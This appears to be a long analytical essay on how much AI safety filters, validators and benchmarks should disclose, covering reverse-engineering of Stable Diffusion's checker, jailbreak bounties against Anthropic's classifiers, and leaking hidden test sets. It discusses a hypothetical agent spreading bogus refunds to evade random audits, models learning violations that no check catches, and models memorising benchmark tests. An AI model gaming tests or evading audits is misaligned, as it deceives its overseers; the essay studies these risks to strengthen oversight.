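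But if many businesses install the same classifier, they share its mistakes. Swire made this point about Microsoft Outlook, where someone who learned to break into one copy might have learned to break into all of them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, had a related worry about values, that a whole industry might adopt one company's idea of what is safe.

Nolan also reports a concern that the tools could give businesses a false sense of security. It would help if AI developers followed a recommendation from Hall and colleagues to document the threats a system isn't meant to withstand as thoroughly as those it is, since security engineers already list both. For example, a classifier's owner might state that nobody has tested it in Portuguese. Attackers can read that too, but a business in Lisbon needs to know it before relying on the filter.

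## What outsiders learned about filters that were hidden, published or documented

The business in Lisbon could also test the filter by running a few hundred Portuguese messages through it and counting the mistakes, as long as the owner gives the business access and doesn't change the filter soon afterward. If the business can't run a test, it has to rely on whatever the owner publishes.

The auditability argument for disclosure is that owners' claims about their filters are sometimes wrong or incomplete, and outsiders can discover this only if they have something to check. Pakzad argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) that filters shape what users see but get far less scrutiny than the models they protect. Historically, most were proprietary classifiers that outsiders knew only through "unexplained refusals".

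The argument is convincing in general, but it doesn't settle what an owner should release. The history of some well-known filters shows that outsiders can check different things depending on whether the owner releases code, weights or error rates.

### Stable Diffusion's public code and hidden list

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety checker that blacked out explicit pictures. The checker's code was public but undocumented, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues read the code to work out what the checker did (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

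The checker relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a phrase into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so a photograph of a dog should end up close to the word "dog". The checker stores the embeddings of 17 phrases that describe unwanted content. It computes the embedding *x* of each finished picture and compares it with each stored embedding *c* by cosine similarity:

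$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program blocks the picture if the result for any of the 17 concepts exceeds that concept's threshold.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and one stored concept is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.7. A picture at (4, 3) has a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, so the program blocks it. A picture at (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 and passes. The real checker also stores three "special care" concepts. If a picture is close to one of these, the program lowers the thresholds for all 17 other concepts. If this lowered the threshold in the example to 0.55, the program would block the second picture too.

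Anyone could read and rerun this procedure, but nobody could tell from the code what it blocked, because the file contained the 17 embeddings without the phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were about nudity or sex rather than violence or gore, so the checker let violent pictures through, including those of children. The three special care concepts all described children, so the developers had evidently thought about protecting children, but only from sexual content.

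The researchers had already found, by generating violent pictures, that the checker let them through. The list showed that this happened because the checker had never been set up to look for violence. Its developers could have started to fix that by adding a few concepts, whereas a classifier that tries to detect violence and often misses it needs better training. A company building a drawing app for children on top of Stable Diffusion needed to know that the checker didn't look for violence, and the name "safety checker" might well have led it to assume that it did.

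The list also explained some false rejects. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate the rate well (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 79%), but the contrast is hard to dismiss. A user who saw only the blocked pictures could reasonably have suspected the developers of political bias. Because the researchers had the list, they could see that CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "NSFW" ("not safe for work"). That looks more like an accident of CLIP's training.

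The developers told the researchers that they had hidden the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid point but think the disadvantages of hiding the phrases outweigh it. The developers' reason is unrelated to security, and a content warning above the list would have mostly addressed it. After the paper came out, the researchers learned that LAION, a group that builds open datasets, had a plain version of the list in a public repository, with no explanation of its purpose. Stable Diffusion's developers hadn't mentioned this repository when a user asked them what the concepts were.

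A hidden list can also conceal censorship. Someone could add an eighteenth embedding for a protest slogan or an opposition leader, and a reader of the code would see only another row of numbers. Rando and colleagues warn about such misuse and note that people had raised a similar concern about DALL·E, whose blocked concepts OpenAI hadn't listed.

"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" recommends that developers document their safety measures fully, keep a public and regularly updated record of known failures, and name a contact for people who find new ones. It also favours releasing models in stages. Stability AI gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion 12 days before the public but added the checker only three days before the public release, which left little time to test it. The paper also recommends removing unwanted pictures from the training data, which it considers likely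 to be much more effective than any output filter.

The checker's overall error rates remained unknown even though outsiders had the code, the thresholds and the recovered list. Rando and colleagues looked for examples of failure and say their search wasn't exhaustive. To measure the rates, someone would have had to assemble a representative collection of pictures and judge each one.

### Public weights and a policy that the user writes

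OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair of open classifiers whose release divided the experts in Nolan's article, has no fixed list of concepts to hide. A business writes its policy in ordinary language, and the classifier reads the policy along with the message, reasons about them and assigns a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the two models, which differ in size, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, a similar classifier that OpenAI keeps for itself:

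| Model | Every policy labelled correctly | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column understate the models' accuracy on a single policy, because OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. If there were ten policies and a model had an independent 93% chance of being right on each, it would get all ten right only 0.93^10 = 48% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't convert 46.3% into an accuracy for a single policy.

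The F1 scores are more familiar but hide something too. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier with 95% recall and 73.6% precision has the same F1, 82.9%, as one with 73.6% recall and 95% precision. The first misses 5% of harmful messages and the second misses 26%, which is a big difference to a business running a forum for teenagers. Neither F1 nor precision gives the share of harmless messages a classifier blocks, because that share also depends on how many harmless messages there are.

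OpenAI is fairly open about the models' limitations. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can beat one that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its own Safety Reasoner should look at. The models write out their reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. This could mislead a moderator who reads the reasoning to find out why the classifier blocked a message.

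OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, including Portuguese, and they did about as well as the models they were built from. But the test used general-knowledge exam questions, and OpenAI states that the test doesn't directly measure how well the models classify content, so the business in Lisbon should be careful about relying on the results.

Since the weights are public, the business can fill this gap itself. Pakzad's team did something similar for refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers scored chatbot answers to 120 pairs of scenarios across five languages, and the team turned the recurring failures into policies in English and Farsi. Filters that could only read text often approved claims they had no way to verify, such as that an aid organisation existed, when the team tested them with these policies. They also gave different scores under the English and Farsi versions of the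 same policy. A user who saw only refusals would have struggled to discover this.

Public weights also let competitors test each other's filters. Mistral, a French AI company, compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with its own open classifier, Shieldstral, which has about a seventh as many parameters. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, the two tied with an F1 of 84.9% across a set of text benchmarks, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4-12B scored 69.1%. On rules that were new or differed from Shieldstral's training categories, OpenAI's model scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. That result is more believable because Mistral designed the test and its own model lost. Mistral still considers Shieldstral more practical because it answers each question with "yes" or "no" instead of a long passage of reasoning. The probabilities of the two words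 give a score between zero and one.

A business that downloads either model can keep its copy and rerun an old case years later, subject to the rounding problems described earlier. But outsiders can't learn from the weights which examples OpenAI used in training or what policy a particular business has written. If a forum used a completely open classifier with a secret policy, its members would know no more about what it blocks than Stable Diffusion's users did. Outsiders also can't run Safety Reasoner, which did best of the four on two of the three tests.

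### Anthropic's published results and private weights

Anthropic has published the design of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that check Claude's replies, and many test results, but it keeps the weights private. So that others can test the filters, it pays outsiders to attack them through the same kind of access customers have.

In its 2025 paper on the first version, Anthropic described offering up to $15,000 to people who could get a protected model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions with a single method. Nobody had succeeded after an estimated 3,000 hours, but the prototype they attacked blocked too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, of which 86% succeeded without the filter and 4.4% with it. The filter raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run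 the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of questions, and the company paid out $55,000. The public and the invited testers attacked different versions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that one group's results may not hold for another.

The latest version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, needs much less computing power. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. This takes one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. That baseline isn't the 2025 system, so it would be wrong to divide 23.7% by 40. Anthropic reports that attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

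Anthropic has published more numbers than most companies, including some unfavorable results. But all of them come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't break them down. For example, the 0.05% rate for blocked traffic is an average over everyone who uses Claude. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about nuclear medicine, and the filter blocks half of those and nothing else. The overall rate would be 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05%, but hospital physicists would still find Claude useless for that work.

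Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Fable 5, whose filters Anthropic deliberately made stricter. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist called the model unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear", and that the filters flagged other users' analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, found that Fable 5 sent 8–9% of its benchmark tasks to a weaker model. This doesn't contradict the 0.05% figure, which is for ordinary traffic and a different version of the filter.

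Artificial Analysis could count those diversions without seeing any weights because Anthropic marks them. Showing a filter's verdict discloses little, but it lets anyone with an account measure false rejects on tasks they know are harmless. Measuring false accepts is harder because a tester needs a collection of harmful requests and someone qualified to judge the answers.

### Error rates for a classifier that few people may test

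Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so almost no outside researchers can legally assemble a test set and count how many images a filter misses. They depend on the owner's figures more than with any other kind of filter, and until recently they had very few. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) called it the field's "open secret" that nobody could say how well its algorithms work.

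A model card is a short document that gives a model's purpose, performance and weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed the idea in 2019, and most of the AI industry now uses it in some form. François and colleagues argue that the lack of model cards in child safety causes practical problems. In their experience, organisations routinely give up on detection tools because they can't evaluate the tools or work out how to integrate them. They add that a lack of technical information has halted some child safety programmes in the EU.

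On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* together with the new classifier. The card covers the classifier's architecture, data and data handling, training, two kinds of evaluation, results by demographic group, intended uses and known limitations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

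ROOST isn't a neutral judge, because it makes free safety tools and connected one of them to OpenAI's classifier for the launch. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) isn't fully neutral either, since François of ROOST is one of its five authors. But it highlights the card's most uncomfortable figure. The main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

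The difference looks even larger when measured by misses. The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of those in the other groups, so the former were roughly two and a half to four times as likely to get through. An overall average could easily have hidden this. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, it would still catch about 85% overall.

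Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that, if the test images resemble real ones, the abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The tags use US racial categories, which don't measure how a person looks. The cause of the gap isn't known, but the training images may have included too few Black children. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, and trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted material from past cases with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of abuse. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

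Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would send reviewers 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many that show abuse. It also reports OpenAI's claim that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which nearly follows from the first estimate. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising the share from 10% to 19%. The 10% is hypothetical, but the share would also nearly double from 2% or 40%.

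Three companies also tried the classifier before the launch, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures can't be compared directly because the first measures precision at one confidence level, the second depends on the company's rules for banning people, and the third measures recall for one type of image.

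ROOST praises OpenAI for explaining why precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. On a test set that is half abusive, 99.9% of its flags are correct. If a website runs the same classifier on a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, it catches 85 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless images, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A small website that knew only the test result would hire far too few reviewers, and might report innocent people if it didn't review the flags.

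OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only through its API and only to organisations it has vetted, which must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. These organisations can measure how often flags are correct on their own platforms, but they can't easily measure what the classifier misses, because nobody reviews most of the images it passes. Academics may not get access at all. Outsiders therefore know the 61.3% figure but can't reproduce it. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has started its own research on the accuracy of such tools.

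### When competitors publish nothing comparable

Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers of these classifiers don't publish model cards, so it's impossible to know whether their classifiers do any better. Documentation for programmers isn't enough to find out. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, for example, explains that a classifier the company offers with the child safety group Thorn first turns an image or video into an embedding. That helps programmers, but customers can't learn from a description of the method how often the classifier misses abuse material.

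OpenAI's figures therefore invite an unfair comparison. A customer who compares its 61.3% with a vendor that publishes no figure may prefer that vendor, whose classifier could be much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases probably exist in other classifiers, given what researchers have found in text moderation and image filtering. That's a sensible guess, but it isn't evidence about any particular product, and it doesn't excuse OpenAI's gap. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figure and should have to show that it has improved.

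ROOST calls the result a "tragedy of first movers" because evaluation is difficult, the law restricts the material, and whoever publishes first takes the criticism. It offers a modest remedy in Coop, its free review tool, which displays a model card for every classifier that customers can connect. If the developer hasn't supplied a card, the fields stay empty, so customers can see that information is missing. A large customer could go further and refuse to buy a classifier that comes without error rates.

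### Which disclosure answers which question

Outsiders ask several different questions about a filter, and an owner can answer one of them fully while leaving the others open:

| Question | What an outsider needs | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what should it block? | The full specification, including what it doesn't cover | A name such as "safety checker", or code without the list |
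| Error rates: how often is it wrong? | False accepts and false rejects with counts, the threshold, and a description of the test data | An F1 score or a flag rate alone |
| Unequal errors: who bears the mistakes? | Both error rates for each group, with the number of examples | An overall average |
| Hidden censorship: does it block anything it shouldn't? | The complete list of rules, and a way to confirm that the filter uses it | A sample of the rules, or a test on random messages |
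| Changes over time: is it still the same filter? | A version number with every verdict, a dated list of changes, and new error rates after each one | Results from the launch |

None of these answers strictly requires public weights. Weights let outsiders measure error rates themselves instead of trusting the owner, which is very useful for ordinary text but doesn't help a researcher who has no lawful test images.

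Outsiders can often test a text filter for unequal errors, without access to its weights, by filling a template sentence with different groups and comparing the scores. OpenAI used similar templates to correct one of its earlier moderation classifiers, which tended to treat some sentences as hateful because of the group they named. It filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a real group or a random object like a black blanket, and trained the classifier to treat the sentences about groups as hateful and those about objects as safe. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure of precision across all thresholds where 1 is perfect. OpenAI says this reduced the bias "to some degree".

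Hidden censorship is the hardest thing to rule out by testing. If a filter blocks a topic that comes up in one message out of 100,000, a test on 10,000 random messages has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers can check a topic directly only if they think of it. If the filter works from a list, publishing the whole list shows everything it blocks, provided the owner really uses that list. A trained classifier contains no such list, so even if its weights are public, outsiders can only search for blocked topics.

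Findings about a filter can go out of date when its developer changes it. OpenAI says that it has continuously improved its image filter since the launch of GPT-4o's image generator, so a published error rate describes the filter on only one date. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter after finding a safety issue and acknowledged that the filter then blocked harmless coding tasks more often. OpenAI includes a date in the name of one of its text classifiers, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which at least lets a researcher state exactly what she tested.

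### Liability and trade secrets

Companies worry that publishing a weakness will bring criticism or lawsuits. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk doesn't remove it, and that nobody can compare or improve systems whose weaknesses are secret. These are good reasons for society to want disclosure, but they don't address a company lawyer's worry that the 61.3% figure will be quoted in court.

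The lawyer's worry is reasonable, though secrecy protects the company less than it may seem. In the United States, people who sue a company can often obtain its internal test results, so a company that measured a gap and hid it may look worse in court than one that warned its customers. A warning also lets customers lower the threshold or send more images to human reviewers. Customers who weren't warned have a reason to blame the supplier.

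Secrecy gives the most legal protection to a company that never measured the gap, and failing to measure it is the worst outcome for children. Voluntary publication therefore probably won't be enough. If every supplier had to run the same tests and publish the results, no company would suffer for going first, and none could gain by not testing. A law could also limit how far published results can be used against a company that acts on them, but it shouldn't protect a company that publishes a gap and ignores it.

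Offenders can read such figures too, but the classifier still flags most of the images even in the group where it does worst.

The trade-secret objection is strongest for weights and labelled training data, which are expensive to produce and which a competitor could copy. It is weak for error rates. A competitor learns nothing about how to build OpenAI's classifier from knowing that it catches 61.3% of one group of images. OpenAI may lose some customers if it publishes the figure, but it is ordinary competition for customers to leave because they know how well a product works.

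A detailed specification falls somewhere in between. Experts may spend months deciding exactly which biology content to permit, and a competitor could save that time by copying the result. The owner can reasonably keep some worked examples private and still publish which subjects the filter does and doesn't cover. Stable Diffusion's developers could have said in one sentence that the checker looked for nudity and sexual content but not violence.

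## Publishing the rules while keeping test cases, samples or lists secret

The owner of a validator can publish what it looks for while keeping secret the specific cases it checks against. Schools similarly publish the syllabus but keep the exam paper secret until the day of the exam. Cryptography makes the same division under Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows the system, as long as the key is secret.

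The secret part of a validator works like a key only if the owner can replace it cheaply and outsiders can understand the rules without it. The usual candidates differ a lot on both points:

| Secret part | Cost of replacing it | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of outputs to inspect | Almost nothing | Very little, if the owner publishes old draws |
| Test items | Somebody has to write and check new ones | Find mistakes in the items |
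| A list of hazards | High, because the hazards stay the same | Tell exactly what the validator blocks |

The hidden list of concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker worked poorly as a secret key because its developers couldn't replace nudity with another concept and users couldn't see that the list omitted violence.

### Random checks

Even if the shop limits the total refund for each order, a dishonest agent could spread bogus refunds over several orders. Suppose the shop announces that its staff will investigate a randomly chosen 5% of refunded orders. An agent that makes bogus refunds on 20 orders has a 36% chance (0.95^20) that staff look at none of them. With 60 orders, the chance falls to 5%. The agent gains little from knowing the rules and the investigation rate, because to avoid being caught it would need to know which orders will be picked.

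More generally, if each of *k* independent secret checks catches a violation with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is about 89%, so ten weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one.

It matters a lot whether the checks are independent. In the shop's audit, the random draw makes them very nearly independent however clever the agent is, although the staff still have to recognise a bogus refund when they see one. Ten different tests of the same code may not be independent, because they may all miss the same violations. Suppose that each test has a 40% chance of catching any violation in one half of the total, and that no test ever catches the other half. Each test still catches 20% of violations on average, but ten tests together catch only about 50%, and a hundred would do no better.

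A designer can also catch more violations than the formula predicts by choosing checks that complement each other. Five tests that each catch a different fifth of the possible violations have *q* = 0.2, and together they catch all of them. Adding a test that catches what the others miss is usually more useful than adding more tests of the same type.

More checks also mean more false rejects. If each of ten independent checks wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs, about 10% of honest outputs will fail at least one.

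An agent can also get a violation past the validator by resubmitting it, if the validator draws new checks each time. A violation that each draw has an 89% chance of catching has about a 90% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The owner can avoid this by keeping the same draw for the same order and sending the case to a person after a few failures.

A verdict that depends on a random draw can still be reproduced if the program computes the draw from a secret number, called a seed, and saves the seed in the log. If the shop publishes each month's seed after the month ends, anyone with the order numbers can recompute which orders it should have investigated. This check is convincing only if the shop couldn't pick a convenient seed after seeing the orders.

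### When a penalty deters cheating

So far the checks only catch violations. If the owner can also penalise them, a fairly low chance of being caught may be enough. Suppose an agent gains *G* when a violation passes and loses *L* when a check catches it, which happens with probability *p*. On average, a violation earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so it doesn't pay if

$$L > \frac{1 - p}{p}\, G$$

The penalty must be more than $600 to deter a bogus $150 refund claim if a single check has a 20% chance of catching it. With ten independent checks, each with the same 20% chance, a penalty above about $18 is enough.

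An AI agent has no money of its own, so the penalty must take another form. During training, the developer can subtract reward for every violation a check catches, and *G* and *L* are then amounts of reward. After training, the business that runs the agent can lose its account. If the validator only blocks the output and lets the agent try again, *L* is just the effort of one more attempt, which is close to zero, so the checks deter very little.

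If the checks share a blind spot, penalties in training may also teach the model to commit violations that no check can catch, instead of behaving honestly. The model earns *G* for such a violation and never loses *L*.

### Volkswagen and the test that everyone knew

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to pass a known test. The official emissions test took place in a laboratory and followed a published schedule of speeds. Software in the cars detected the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during testing. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

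Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed Volkswagen with a test the company hadn't prepared for. They measured emissions with portable instruments while driving cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

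After the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in September 2015, US regulators told manufacturers that they would add tests under normal driving conditions but declined to say what the tests would be. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. The EU publishes the limits and the permitted range of conditions, but traffic and weather vary from one drive to the next.

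The road test works mainly because it resembles real use, and only partly because it is unpredictable. A manufacturer who wants to pass on any ordinary road has to build a car that is clean on ordinary roads, which is the purpose of the test. But two drives of the same car give different results. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to allow for this variation.

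The owner of an AI validator can similarly take test cases from logged real traffic, which makes it harder for a model to tell a test from ordinary work. The Volkswagen case also illustrates the deterrence condition. The company's penalties and other costs came to more than €30 billion, so *L* was enormous, but the people responsible presumably thought *p* was tiny.

### How a hidden test set leaks

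A random draw is new each time, but owners tend to reuse hidden test items, so every result reveals something about them. A pass-or-fail verdict can rule out at most half of the possibilities on average, which is one bit of information, and a detailed score can reveal more.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how answering questions about a hidden test set weakens its statistical guarantee. If an event has probability at most β for someone who has seen no answers, seeing *k* bits of answers raises that limit to 2^*k* × β. For a filter chosen without feedback and a hidden set of 10,000 cases, the chance that the filter's score on the set is more than 5 percentage points from its true accuracy is at most 2*e*^(−50), or about 4 in 10^22. Seventy yes-or-no answers multiply that bound by 2^70, about 10^21, raising it to 46%.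 The guarantee is then practically worthless, although this is a worst case and most developers will extract much less from 70 answers.

Dwork and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the hidden set but did no better than guessing on fresh data. The hidden-set score was inflated, without any obvious cheating, because the analyst used that set twice, first to choose the attributes and then to measure the result.

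The remedy in the paper, called Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the hidden set and reveals as little as possible:

1. The analyst proposes a classifier, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two agree to within a threshold, say 4 percentage points, the program returns the training figure, which the analyst already knew. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
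3. If they disagree, the program returns the hidden figure with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The threshold is also noisy. For example, an analyst whose classifier scores 80% in training and 79% on the hidden set gets "80%". If the hidden score is 70%, the analyst gets something like 70.4% and has one fewer warning left. The analyst can make a huge number of queries this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, and when the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

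A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, suits a validator better because it only answers yes or no. It limits both the total number of answers and the number of failures it will report. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers and stops after three failures. There are about 167 million ways to place up to three failures among 1,000 answers, so the whole history carries about 27 bits instead of 1,000. In the example above, the bound stays below 1 in 10^13. An honest developer whose submissions nearly always pass can continue for a long time, while someone probing for the boundary soon reaches the failure limit.

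### Leaderboards

Machine learning competitions face this problem because they rank participants by their scores on hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose showing a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, so that participants can't learn from small fluctuations. If the margin is one point and a team's best score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% still shows as 80%. One that scores 81.4% shows as 81%, because scores are also rounded to the nearest point.

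In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard, like the one on the competition site Kaggle, grows in proportion to √*k* for *k* submissions, while the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.26. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed, so honest participants lost very little. But there had been little overfitting in that contest, so the rerun couldn't show much benefit.

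The protection weakens if one participant opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone opens ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as many cases. A safety filter's owner couldn't use the Ladder for individual verdicts, because each user needs a verdict on their own output. The Ladder would be more useful for comparing successive versions of a filter on a hidden test set.

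ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning, lacked such protection when its organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores on them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that teams could infer features of the hidden puzzles, even unintentionally, by noticing which changes raised their scores. The organisers responded by making two hidden sets, one for scores during the competition and another for the final ranking.

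The 2024 report was too optimistic in expecting this to eliminate overfitting to the final set. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model can overfit to puzzles it has never seen if the public ones are similar enough. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, but Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much this helped or whether it was deliberate.

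A validator's public and hidden test cases can resemble each other without causing a problem if both also resemble real use, because a model that learns from the public cases then gets better at the real task. The similarity is a problem when the two sets resemble each other more than either resembles real use.

### Test items in training data

Test items can also leak when a developer trains a model on them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four publicly available base models (models that haven't gone through the final stages of training) a few solved examples and a question, then let them continue writing past the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public set of programming tasks, together with their reference solutions, and copied a typo.

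The most interesting thing about this result is how much the models differ. HumanEval was equally public for all four developers, but the DeepSeek model reproduced only 9% of it and Tencent's only 7%. Publishing test items makes contamination possible, but developers can do a lot to prevent it. (The method can miss items that a model has learned but doesn't happen to write out, so a low figure isn't proof of innocence.)

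When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four to last. This adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of those items without having seen them.

The same paper reports that a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes states rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. It did so on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a task about harmonising a melody for a choir, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. I find that example less convincing than the typo, because textbooks give similar ranges for the four voices. The counts also come from an automatic judge and only one attempt per task.

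### Two benchmarks, one public and one mostly private

If publishing test items spoils them, a private benchmark should be better than a public one. Two well-known audits from 2026 let us examine this:

| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix bugs in real software | Solve advanced mathematics problems |
| Origin of the items | Public software projects | Mathematicians wrote them for the benchmark |
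| Who can read them | Anyone | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for a subset, except for 12 public problems |
| What the review covered | 138 of 500 problems, which a model often failed | The whole set, 350 problems |
| Share with faults | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 42% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results of the first audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the task, so a correct solution that used any other name failed every test in the file.

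The 59.4% is a share of the hardest problems, the only ones audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI also found that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. The models had no access to the tests while working on a task, but the tests and the fixes were on the internet. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

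That kind of contamination is the strongest argument for secrecy, but secrecy has to start early. Hiding SWE-bench Verified after building it would have done little good, because the bug fixes and release notes were already public. For the same reason, OpenAI now wants more benchmarks that experts write privately from scratch. In the meantime, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

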